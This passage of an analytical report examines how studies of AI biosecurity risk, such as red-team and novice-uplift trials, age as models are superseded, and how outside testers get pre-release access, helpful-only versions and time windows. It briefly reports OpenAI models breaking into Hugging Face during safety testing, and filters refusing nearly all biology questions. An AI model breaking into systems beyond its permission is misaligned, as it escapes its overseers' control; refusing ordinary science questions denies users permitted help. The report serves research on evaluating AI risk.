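In 35 of the 40 records, at least one of the model families tested already had a successor. Only three clearly reran any tests on a newer model. Only seven identified the model precisely enough to show which version was tested.

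Iacono picked the records by hand, with an AI model helping to find candidates, and aimed for variety instead of a representative sample. Nobody else screened the records or checked the coding. All 40 included an OpenAI model, which may reflect how Iacono searched as much as what researchers use. So the 281-day figure applies only to these 40 records and isn't an estimate for the whole field. Counting from the newest model also makes some papers look more up to date than they are, since a paper with one recent model and five old ones gets the age of the recent one.

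Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far studies trail the newest models in capability instead of time. They registered their plan in advance and searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic publications, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026. Of 112,303 results, 18,574 tested a named language model on a practical task, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. An AI model sorted the papers and extracted their details, and the two researchers checked its labels against a sample they had coded themselves.

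They scored models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks and sets at 150 for GPT-5. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the best model tested from that of the best model publicly available when that paper's researchers ran their tests. The median gap, across 12,668 papers with usable scores, was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap is growing by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the same period, so the models in published papers improved about two thirds as fast.

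The estimated gap depends heavily on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text give test dates. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. The median gap would be 14.84 points with no delay between testing and publication, and 3.83 points with a 365-day delay. Among the 746 papers that give a test date and have a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points.

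The lower number has at least two possible explanations. Researchers who record their test dates may also take more care to choose a good model. Or most papers may report tests that are more than 180 days old, in which case the models were closer to the frontier when researchers tested them and the delay came later. The second explanation fits the fact that 3.52 is close to the result for a 365-day delay, but the two are hard to distinguish with the available data. The gap was positive and growing under every assumption tested, so its direction is much more certain than its size.

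This audit compares models on the date of testing, so it mostly captures the wait before testing and any decision to use a weaker or cheaper model. It leaves out the time between testing and publication, including writing and review, which widens the gap by the time the paper comes out.

Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested, with a plausible range from 47.3% to 57.9%. The estimate would be 50.2% using one researcher's labels as the standard and 58.6% using the other's. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each year of publication, while the gap between the tested models and the newest ones also grew.

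### Is slow research really the cause?

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) argue in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* that careful studies are out of date more because of which models researchers choose to test than because of how long the studies take. The calculation at the start assumes that time is the main cause.

A search of PubMed, the main index of medical research, found 11,628 records on language models from January 2023 to June 2026. Of these, 5,775 named a model whose release could be dated. The average time from the release of the newest such model in each record to publication rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

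Randomised trials, which usually give the strongest evidence, tested older models than other study designs did. The median trial appeared 21 months after its model's release, compared with three months for the median preprint. But 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, and only 16% of preprints did. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked only at model families still in development, the difference between designs almost vanished. They concluded that trials are out of date because of which models researchers choose to test, and that researchers could fix this.

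That conclusion is probably too strong. The audit dates each study by the tested model family's latest release at the time of publication. If researchers tested a Claude model in early 2025 and published a year later, the audit would count them as having tested the newest Claude. For families still in development, the measure therefore leaves out most of the time a trial took, and we would expect the designs to look similar whether or not trials are slow. The comparison also includes only 22 randomised trials, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues say it can't rule out an effect of study length.

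The labels can also overstate the lag. The audit groups ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 in one family with a median lag of two years, but ChatGPT is a product that has run on many models, so some of those studies probably tested something newer than GPT-3.5. Gringras and Salahshoor faced the same ambiguity, and their median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points when they guessed the model from the date instead.

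Still, Bin Tareaf and colleagues are right that the choice of model can outweigh everything else. For example, GPT-4 was 821 days old when RAND published the grading report, a gap too long for writing and review to plausibly explain. The Active Site trial's organisers, by contrast, used the newest models they could.

### What carries over to think tanks

None of these audits samples think tanks. Gringras and Salahshoor excluded reports that were neither peer-reviewed nor on a preprint server, and they did not cover biosecurity. Most of the audited papers are also much cheaper to produce than a red-team study, since the researchers typically put a set of questions to a chatbot and score the answers. There is no good reason to expect think-tank studies to have the same 281-day median or 10-point capability gap.

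Formal publication seems to add delay here too. Iacono found a large difference between journal articles and preprints, but these were different papers and may have differed in other ways. Brent and McKelvey published the same paper by both routes, and the formal one added 202 days. That is only one paper, though, and RAND published the final version of Mouton and colleagues' study only about three months after the preliminary one.

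Because Mouton and colleagues didn't name the models they tested, readers also can't look up how old the models were or how many successors they have.

Think-tank studies may generalise to "AI" less often. Brent and McKelvey name all three of their models in the summary, although the title refers to foundation models in general. But think tanks' readers are less likely than academics to read the methods section, so a broad title can be more misleading.

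Think tanks should usually choose better models, since a team that wants to know the worst an attacker could do has a reason to test the strongest model it can get. But even a model that was the best on the market at release falls behind during the study. At 12.5 points a year, the model in the 275-day example would end up about nine points behind the frontier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days apart, so that study would be a bit like publishing results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet the week its fourth successor launched. The index measures general ability, though, so a nine-point lead needn't mean that the newer model is much more useful for planning an attack.

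## Why do think tanks mostly test models that are already public?

Testing a model before release would let a think tank start sooner and let the developer use the results in deciding whether to launch, but think tanks seldom get the chance. The developer chooses who sees an unreleased model and usually gives testers only a few days or weeks, which is long enough to run a benchmark but too short for a study like RAND's. Testing a public model also has advantages, chiefly that the developer has no control over the study.

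### How pre-release access works

Most access to private models depends on the developer's goodwill. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), former METR researcher Lawrence Chan points out that companies share these models voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side." Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also says that several companies have chosen to give some outside organisations early access.

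Europe comes closest to requiring early access for outside testers. Developers that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise these testers "appropriate" access, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code doesn't explain what appropriate access means, and that testers often get much less time. In the United States, a 2026 order asks developers to give the government access to some models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. That scheme is voluntary, R&D World reports, and it gives think tanks no early access.

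The developer picks a tester and agrees with it which risks to examine. The developer then gives the tester a connection to one or more checkpoints, which are versions of the model from during or near the end of training. The tester runs its tests through that connection and reports its findings to the developer. Some of the findings appear in the system card, a document that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and testing.

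The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers and includes some of their own answers about the terms they set for outside testers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gave testers higher usage limits than ordinary customers, but still capped their usage. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the longest continuous access for any outside tester was between two and three weeks. According to Axios, testers often have to share a single connection, so they hit its limit before they can finish a large test.

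Contracts also limit what testers can publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from the pre-release period, and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Anthropic lets testers publish after a company review, which may remove material. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of what the testers found.

These reviews don't necessarily distort the findings. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR wrote that one such review hadn't changed its conclusions. But Paskov and colleagues note that researchers' ability to secure publishing rights can depend on their bargaining power. A think tank has little of that power when it needs the developer's model more than the developer needs its help.

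### Who gets in

The table lists outside testers that four developers have named for recent models. The first three rows come from the Future of Life Institute and the last from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model with different safeguards, offered to the public as Fable and to vetted users as Mythos.

| Model | Outside testers and partners |
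| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the British and American government institutes, individual red-teamers |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Scale AI, Handshake AI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR, Frontier Design Group and Dyno Therapeutics, for AI research and biology |

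The organizations on these lists are companies, specialist nonprofits and government institutes, not think tanks. RAND has a way to get access through Canary, its joint project with METR, but it isn't on any of the lists. The lists may be incomplete, since developers don't have to name everyone they work with.

Think tanks have fewer opportunities to test unreleased models from developers other than the four biggest American ones. The Chinese company Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing its GLM 5 model, and the Future of Life Institute found no public details of any such testing for the latest models from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral.

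Developers probably prefer specialist testers such as SecureBio and Apollo because they can bring tests they have already built and used on the previous model, and work under terms both sides already know. A think tank that comes once a year with a new design would need more of the developer's time and give it less to compare with earlier models.

### How long testers get

Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures from system cards and METR's reports. An AI model did much of the searching. The table shows some of these figures and adds METR's time with Claude Mythos 5.1.

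| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
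| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR had less time with o1-preview in 2024 than with any later model in the table, and it had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, more than the British institute had with Claude Opus 4.6. But the British institute's time fell from eight days to three working days between two consecutive Claude Opus models. Testers also seem to have had longer in the early years. OpenAI's red-teamers started work on snapshots of GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024, although OpenAI didn't say how long each tester had. A seven-week exercise might have fitted into that period, but it wouldn't have fitted into any of the periods in the table.

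The figures can also overstate how much time testers have to work. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the experiments it needed would have taken a long time.

### What fits in a week

SecureBio's work on GPT-5.5 shows how much a prepared team can do in a short time. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints from April 2 to April 9, 2026, and OpenAI released the model two weeks later. In those eight days, SecureBio ran four question-and-answer benchmarks, a test of which questions the model would refuse, and two sets of longer computer-based tasks. It repeated most of these tests at least ten times to get stable averages. Three experts with doctorates also spent a combined 22 hours or so talking to the model.

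SecureBio could do this because it had written the tests and collected the human experts' scores long before April.

A red-team exercise like RAND's would be hard to fit into a pre-release access window. Its limit of 80 hours per participant comes to ten working days, the same length as METR's access to Claude Mythos 5.1, but all 45 participants would have had to clear two full weeks on dates the developer set, perhaps at short notice. The scenarios would have had to be ready in advance, and the experts would have scored the plans after the window closed. A two-week exercise would also measure something different from RAND's seven-week one. Even if every developer kept to the EU code's 20 business days, the window would be three weeks shorter than RAND's exercise.

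Developers do run studies with people before release, but these are much smaller. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical crop disease, a fifth of the time RAND allowed. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft an attack plan. Of the seven developers it lists, only Anthropic had any such trial.

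Short testing windows also push outside testers towards methods they already have. Charnock and colleagues write that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed. They can find obvious problems, but they can't say with much confidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

### Versions without refusals

Most public models have at least two layers of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs.

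Developers can give outside testers a model with its filters switched off but its training to refuse harmful requests left in place, or a "helpful-only" version with neither. OpenAI and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they gave at least one outside tester a helpful-only version before release. Google DeepMind turned off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. Anthropic says it gives outside testers versions with refusal training, without it, or both.

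Evaluators who get an unlocked version of a model may not get the most unlocked one. SecureBio's checkpoints of GPT-5.5 had the biology filters off, but the model still fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at one of SecureBio's tasks. On another set of tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio couldn't draw firm conclusions.

Helpful-only versions have problems of their own. Anthropic used one for its red-team exercises on Mythos 5.1 because refusals had been lowering the scores, but it was an earlier snapshot than the model it released, and it still refused occasionally. It may also have been a worse scientific assistant than the final model. Anthropic suspects that some of the weaknesses its experts found, such as overoptimistic plans, were more pronounced in the helpful-only version, and says this slightly reduces its confidence in the results.

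Ordinary customers can't get any of this for the leading closed models. Anthropic relaxes some of Mythos 5.1's biology safeguards for vetted people and organisations, though it isn't clear that a team planning mock attacks would qualify. Outside researchers can sometimes get the filters turned off on public models, as the Active Site trial's organisers did. With an open-weight model they don't need permission, and they can retrain it on their own data.

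### What testing public models loses

The most obvious drawback of testing public models is that the results come too late to influence the decision to release them. If a model is dangerous, people may misuse it while the researchers are writing. The study can still affect the model's safeguards or the next model.

Safeguards can also hide the abilities a study is meant to measure. LLM A in the RAND study refused many questions, and the problem has grown since. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters blocked many scientific questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Vals AI, an independent testing company, found that the model refused nearly every question on biology and cybersecurity. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered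 the refused questions and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

The 93% isn't really a score for Fable 5, and the 56% is a poor measure of how much science the model knows. In Anthropic's apps, the switch to Opus 4.8 appeared only in a separate log, so a research team that overlooked the log could have attributed one model's answers to another. Participants in a red-team study might spend weeks using the wrong model.

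Other developers' models, and older ones, can be just as hard to test. On one of SecureBio's laboratory knowledge tests, the public version of GPT-5.4 refused to answer 35% of the questions, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. On the questions they answered, both scored higher than pre-release GPT-5.5. A think tank that counted refusals as wrong answers would have ranked them far too low.

This matters most for worst-case questions. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A study of Fable 5 with its safeguards on might find that it doesn't help attackers. That would be good evidence that the safeguards work, at least against people who don't try hard to beat them, but weak evidence about what the model could do without safeguards.

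Fable 5 also came with the condition that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions on the model under that condition. A think tank with sensitive attack scenarios might well do the same.

### Models at work inside the laboratories

A public model may not be the strongest one in use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies developing them, and this is now normal. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily research before its release, when METR judged it likely to be more capable than any public model. Anthropic has also described two other models that it doesn't plan to release publicly, which think tanks can test only if Anthropic invites them.

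Pre-release testing doesn't always finish before this internal use begins, either. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal deployment, when many teams in the company already had the model for normal work. Meta's outside testers finished before its model was broadly deployed internally.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, thinks testing should start during training. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote in a post that Axios quotes, because a clever model with bad aims could do damage during training or the company's own tests. A recent example came a week before the Axios article, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already made a similar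 case, recommending earlier testing and better forecasting over more tests just before release.

Hobbhahn's argument is strong for harm that a model causes itself but weaker for misuse by people, which RAND studied. Except through theft or misuse by an insider, people generally can't misuse a model until the developer gives them access. Most of the risk of public misuse begins at release, so think tanks that study terrorism lose less by waiting for release than researchers who study AI systems acting on their own do.

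### What testing public models gains

A think tank that buys access like any other customer doesn't need the developer's approval to publish. OpenAI, for example, lets testers publish evaluations of a released model without asking, but those who want to report on the pre-release period must ask first. The think tank can also choose what to study, including risks the developer would rather not discuss, and it doesn't have to worry about losing access to the next model if its report is critical.

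Independence also makes the evidence easier for readers to weigh. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 includes METR's summary of its work on the model. In a footnote, METR says it used another source of information that it can't disclose yet. METR may have had good reasons to rely on it, but outsiders can't judge how much it mattered. Payment can raise doubts too. OpenAI offers all its outside testers compensation, which some decline, and Google DeepMind pays its testers. Both say payment never depends on the results.

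Public models are also the ones people use. As *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out, a test of Fable 5 without its filters would describe a version the public can't reach. Testing with the safeguards on is the right way to find out what a would-be attacker could get from a chatbot this month, provided participants are free to try to bypass the safeguards. The result may not last, because the developer can change the filters at any time.

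When a model is public, other researchers can check the work by repeating the test while the model is still available, and the developer can't pick which runs outsiders see. Charnock and colleagues list both among the benefits of stable access. A model tested before release may not exactly match the public version. Google DeepMind, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between its final safety evaluations and release. Developers sometimes change public models too, so results from a public model are only easier to check if the researchers record which version they used.

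### Why developers restrict access, and what testers say

Developers' main worry about third-party access is security. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sorted the risks into seven categories, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen login details. Their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, draws on workshops with testers, developers and security specialists. Google supported the project. A developer might reasonably fear that someone will break into a tester's account and use a helpful-only model for real attacks, or learn from a leak how to defeat the public version's filters.

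Developers also worry about commercial secrecy, because some kinds of access reveal how they built a model. For instance, testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out details of its size and design. People who test models for several companies could also accidentally carry know-how from one to another.

Staff time is also a constraint. Somebody at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions and watch for misuse, often in the same weeks that the company is preparing a launch. Longer test periods may delay the release, and they can leave testers with an outdated checkpoint because the developer keeps changing the model.

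Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this with methods that other industries already use. Testers can work on the company's premises or through a connection that doesn't give them a copy of the model. Developers can issue accounts that expire, log everything testers do and require non-disclosure agreements. Standard terms would shorten negotiations, and each test could have one contact at the company. Hurel and colleagues also think shared rules would help, since developers now restrict access partly because there is no agreed definition of secure access.

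These replies are convincing for a team of three running benchmarks, but a study like RAND's is a harder case. It puts few trade secrets at risk because it needs little technical access; participants only type questions and read answers. However, 33 of RAND's 45 participants used a chatbot. If they had been testing an unreleased model, each of them would have known about it and could have asked an unfiltered model for dangerous help. A developer could supervise them all on its own premises, but it would be hard to do so for seven weeks, and the think tank would lose some of its independence.

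Chan told Axios that short windows and limited connections both result from access being voluntary, so better security alone might not lead developers to offer more time.

Longer windows would have drawbacks for the public as well as the developer. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a wide gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand AI and react to it in time. If a developer held back a model for months so that a think tank could finish a study, but kept using it internally, outsiders would know less about it in the meantime.

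## What can a study of a superseded model still tell us?

A measurement of how much a chatbot helped its users in summer 2023 still describes that chatbot after the developer releases a new model. Inferences from that chatbot to the ones people use now become weaker, some much faster than others.

### Which claims date fastest

Iacono uses two sentences to show that a model's age is different from whether a claim is still current. The statement that GPT-4o scored 68% on a test in September 2024 will stay true, but "Large language models achieve 68%" applies the same score to a group of models that keeps changing. A study of a 500-day-old model can therefore still be the best evidence about that model, while a three-week-old benchmark result can already mislead if its conclusion is about "AI" in general.

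Later papers sometimes describe the tested models differently from the original study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field from September 2026, attributed Brent and McKelvey's result to "current frontier models", although all three models in their paper came out in 2024. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes RAND's 2023 exercise as a test of GPT-4, although RAND withheld the names of both models.

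Iacono sorts claims into four types by how quickly they become outdated. The table adds an example of each from RAND's exercise or the Active Site trial.

| Type of claim | How quickly it dates | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability or ranking | Quickly, after a major new model | Planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of summer 2023 |
| Behaviour of a product | Quickly, whenever the developer changes the product | LLM A refused many questions |
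| Error patterns and their causes | It varies, since a pattern can persist while scores change | Chatbots often gave novices the wrong DNA sequences |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often slowly | A cell's members mattered more than its chatbot |

Iacono proposes this but hasn't tested whether it predicts which findings last. It does explain why red-team studies go out of date so quickly. Their headline is nearly always a claim of the first type, so the most quoted sentence is the first to go out of date, while the findings about how people worked appear further down the report.

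Elapsed time is also a poor guide to how much has changed. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, OpenAI's reported score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rose from 33.2% to 74.9%, though the company also changed how it ran the test. On a test that models had already nearly mastered, the score might have barely changed. A model can also become more useful without a new release, because people add search, memory or other tools. Iacono therefore recommends updating claims one at a time, starting with those that matter most and are most likely to have changed, instead of treating a whole paper as current or out of date.

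### Why "it could help" usually lasts longer than "it could not"

A finding that a model could help an attacker tends to stay relevant for longer than a finding that it couldn't. The argument goes like this:

1. A developer's new model is usually at least as capable as the one it replaces, including at the task in the study.
2. Attackers can get help from the new model about as easily as they could from the old one.
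3. So if the old model gave attackers a certain amount of help, the new one probably gives at least as much.
4. Nothing in the old result limits how much more the new model can give.

If a new model helps attackers at least as much as the model it replaced, and the older model gave enough help to worry policymakers, then the new one does too. But if the older model gave too little help to worry them, the new one may or may not give enough.

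Good evidence supports the first premise. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models from November 2022 to April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. The top score on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold over that period. Progress has continued since. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at interpreting raw laboratory data.

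Justen tracked the best score at each date, but an individual successor can do worse than its predecessor, particularly if it is smaller and cheaper. The pre-release GPT-5.5 that SecureBio tested scored lower on one test than GPT-5.4 did on the questions it was willing to answer. Someone who wants the most capable help can switch models, though, so the best available model matters more than whether every successor improves.

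The second premise is weaker, because the developer controls who gets the help unless the model is open-weight. Of the three models Brent and McKelvey studied, Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so nobody can now get that model's help through its service. But Llama 3.1 405B is open-weight, and anyone who kept a copy can go on using it exactly as it was in 2024, whatever Meta does. The finding that it could help someone therefore still applies as long as copies exist.

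An attacker who can no longer use Claude 3.5 Sonnet can try its successors, which are more capable but have stricter filters. Claude Fable 5's filters blocked many ordinary scientific questions at launch. So a finding that a hosted product helps attackers can stop being true even as the underlying model becomes more capable. It can become true again if someone gets around the filters or steals an unfiltered version.

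Researchers can quickly check whether refusals have kept pace. *BioTIER* (2026) compares how different models respond to direct questions on biological topics, and testers can rerun a question set like this after each release. Such a test is less informative about determined people, who may rephrase a question or spread it over several models.

### When does a null result last?

A null result can go out of date even if the developer never releases another model. Users get better at asking questions, and other companies build tools on top of the model, which METR thinks can take months. People can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals. Mouton and colleagues pointed out that they hadn't tested any retrained models or any without safeguards, so their result didn't cover every chatbot available to an attacker even in 2023.

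A null result stays useful for longer if the study also measured how far the model fell short. If a chatbot was nowhere near useful, it should take several releases for one to become useful, but if it only just failed, the next release might succeed. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they "did not measure the distance" and called the durability of their finding "an open question". They didn't know whether attack planning was just beyond the 2023 chatbots or so hard that it would always be out of reach.

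The scores give only a crude and not very helpful idea of how much better a chatbot would have to be to raise them. The main cells with a chatbot averaged 3.7 points below the range the researchers labelled satisfactory. The cells without one did only slightly better, so the gap mostly reflects how hard it was for three researchers to write a workable plan in 80 hours each.

Mouton and colleagues also listed reasons for the null result that had nothing to do with the chatbots. The participants may have lacked the knowledge to act like real attackers, or the design of the exercise may have prevented them from producing a good plan. They pointed out that either could produce a null result even if the chatbots were dangerous. Another possible reason was that planning such an attack is very hard for anyone. In support, they noted that biological weapons appear in only 36 of the 209,706 attacks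 in the Global Terrorism Database over about 50 years. That explanation would make the finding more likely to hold for newer models, but the exercise couldn't distinguish it from the other two.

An extra group of cells working with a human expert instead of a chatbot might have helped. If those cells had scored far higher, readers would have known that the test could detect good help and roughly how far the chatbots were from providing it. If they had scored no higher, the null result would have been weak evidence about any chatbot. Adding this group would take money and experts' time, but it would also make the study useful for longer.

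A confidence interval can also limit estimates of how much a superseded model helped. The Active Site trial's pooled analysis made a benefit of more than about 2.6 times on a typical task unlikely, so a reader in 2026 at least has an upper limit on how much mid-2025 models helped novices. RAND's exercise could detect a difference of about one point, but that is a loose limit when the average score was below four.

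### What happened to RAND's null result

By spring 2025, models knew much more biology. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists, and Justen found that it scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text-only questions. Neither result contradicts RAND's, because both concern a later model and a different task that involved no planning. But they remove one reason to expect a chatbot to be useless, which is that it doesn't know enough biology.

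Brent and McKelvey went further and concluded that the models of 2024 had already raised the risk. Their argument addresses an assumption in other people's safety assessments, that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge, the know-how that people get from practice and can't easily put into words. If that were true, a novice would still fail in the lab even with a chatbot that could recite every textbook.

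Brent and McKelvey think it is false. Their main historical case is a Norwegian extremist who had no scientific training and taught himself from online sources to make the bomb he used in 2011. He kept notes, solved problems as they came up and wrote instructions for others. They consider his work harder than routine laboratory work with viruses. They also divide technical success into "elements", such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a language model can describe each in words.

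Finally, as a test case, they talked with the three models about a laboratory procedure for producing a virus and judged the guidance accurate. They argue that existing benchmarks miss much of the danger because a model can help skilled people as well as beginners. They also argue that a user can get help by giving an innocent reason for asking.

The conversations are good evidence that the models could produce accurate guidance, which is what a claim of possibility requires. They are weaker evidence that the guidance makes a difference, because Brent and McKelvey had no comparison group and no novice tried to follow the instructions. Gupta and colleagues make the general point that expert probing can prove that a dangerous capability exists, but can't by itself establish that access to a model systematically helps non-experts.

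The Norwegian case also supports a different conclusion. If a determined person could learn all of that from the internet of 2011, without a chatbot, then practical know-how is a weaker barrier than people assumed, but AI may still add little to what the internet already offers. RAND's 2023 exercise tried to measure how much it adds. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a sympathetic commentary on the paper, leaves open whether AI lowers the barrier or only makes the parts of the work that people can write down "look deceptively easy".

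*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the public models of the same year, finding that they didn't meaningfully raise the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack, compared with having the internet. It also stressed that information is only one part of what an attacker needs. Since both papers cover models from 2024, model age can't explain the disagreement. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* compares chatbots with the internet and requires evidence that better information leads to real harm, while Brent and McKelvey think that accurate guidance is enough to worry about.

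Researchers still disagree about tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak, writing for SecureBio, side with Brent and McKelvey and argue that relying on lab inexperience is a weak security strategy. The Active Site trial partly supports each side. More than half of the novices without AI kept cells alive to the required standard, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But fewer than one in ten in either group completed the core sequence.

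### The uplift studies of 2026

Three more uplift studies came out in 2026, and they measured what people did with the models.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices computer-based biology problems. Ten participants without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did longer coding and design tasks, each participant working under only one condition. The longest tasks took up to 13 hours. The AI models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

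Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

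The chatbots often did better alone than the novices did with them. Some participants presumably overruled correct answers or asked poor questions. The uplift measured in a study of a superseded model may therefore understate what the model could have contributed, since people may learn to use it better.

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a study closer to RAND's. Non-experts wrote attack plans in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios, and experts scored the plans without knowing who had used a model. One group never had a model, another had one from the start, and a third planned without one on the first day and revised with one on the second. The researchers could therefore separate help with writing a plan from help with improving one.

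The study confirmed a material benefit from model assistance only in the radiological scenarios. It confirmed none in biology, the subject of RAND's exercise, although experts sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as good as an expert teacher's. The study covers pre-release models and people with at most part of a relevant degree, so it supports no conclusion about trained biologists or the strongest current models. It does suggest that the rise in benchmark scores since 2023 doesn't automatically lead novices to write better attack plans.

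The third study is much smaller. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus with either a pre-launch version of Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026. The difference between the two models wasn't statistically significant, the sample was small, and one participant's result was an outlier. Beam's developers concluded that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is too strong because every participant used a model, so the comparison could at best show which model helped more. Mouton and colleagues ran a larger study and were more careful, writing that their results "could not disprove the existence of risk".

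| Study | Models | Comparison | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mouton and colleagues | Summer 2023 | Teams planning attacks with and without a chatbot | No significant difference |
| Brent and McKelvey | 2024 | None, since the researchers questioned the models themselves | Accurate guidance on a test case |
| Justen | November 2022 to April 2025 | Models against experts on question sets | o3 scored twice as high as virologists |
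| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly 2025 | Novices with and without AI, on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 | Novices with and without AI, in a laboratory | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues | Pre-release models, reported in 2026 | Non-experts planning with and without a model | Confirmed benefit in radiological scenarios only |
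| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Two models from 2026 | Novices with one model or the other | No significant difference |

These studies leave RAND's result for the chatbots of 2023 intact, but they show that it can't be applied to chatbots in general. Since February 2026, the evidence on whether chatbots help with biology has been mixed, with a fourfold improvement on computer tasks but novices still mostly failing in a real laboratory.

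### Why the laboratory trial disagreed with the benchmarks

The trial and the computer-based study used many of the same models, including o3, the Gemini 2.5 series and Claude Opus 4. Model age therefore isn't a plausible explanation for why one found a large effect and the other found no significant effect. The difference must come from the tasks or the people.

One possibility is that benchmarks reflect how experts use a model. Experts write the questions in technical language, and they have a decent chance of noticing a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues think novices may not know enough to spot a mistake or choose the next question. Some of the work may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot.

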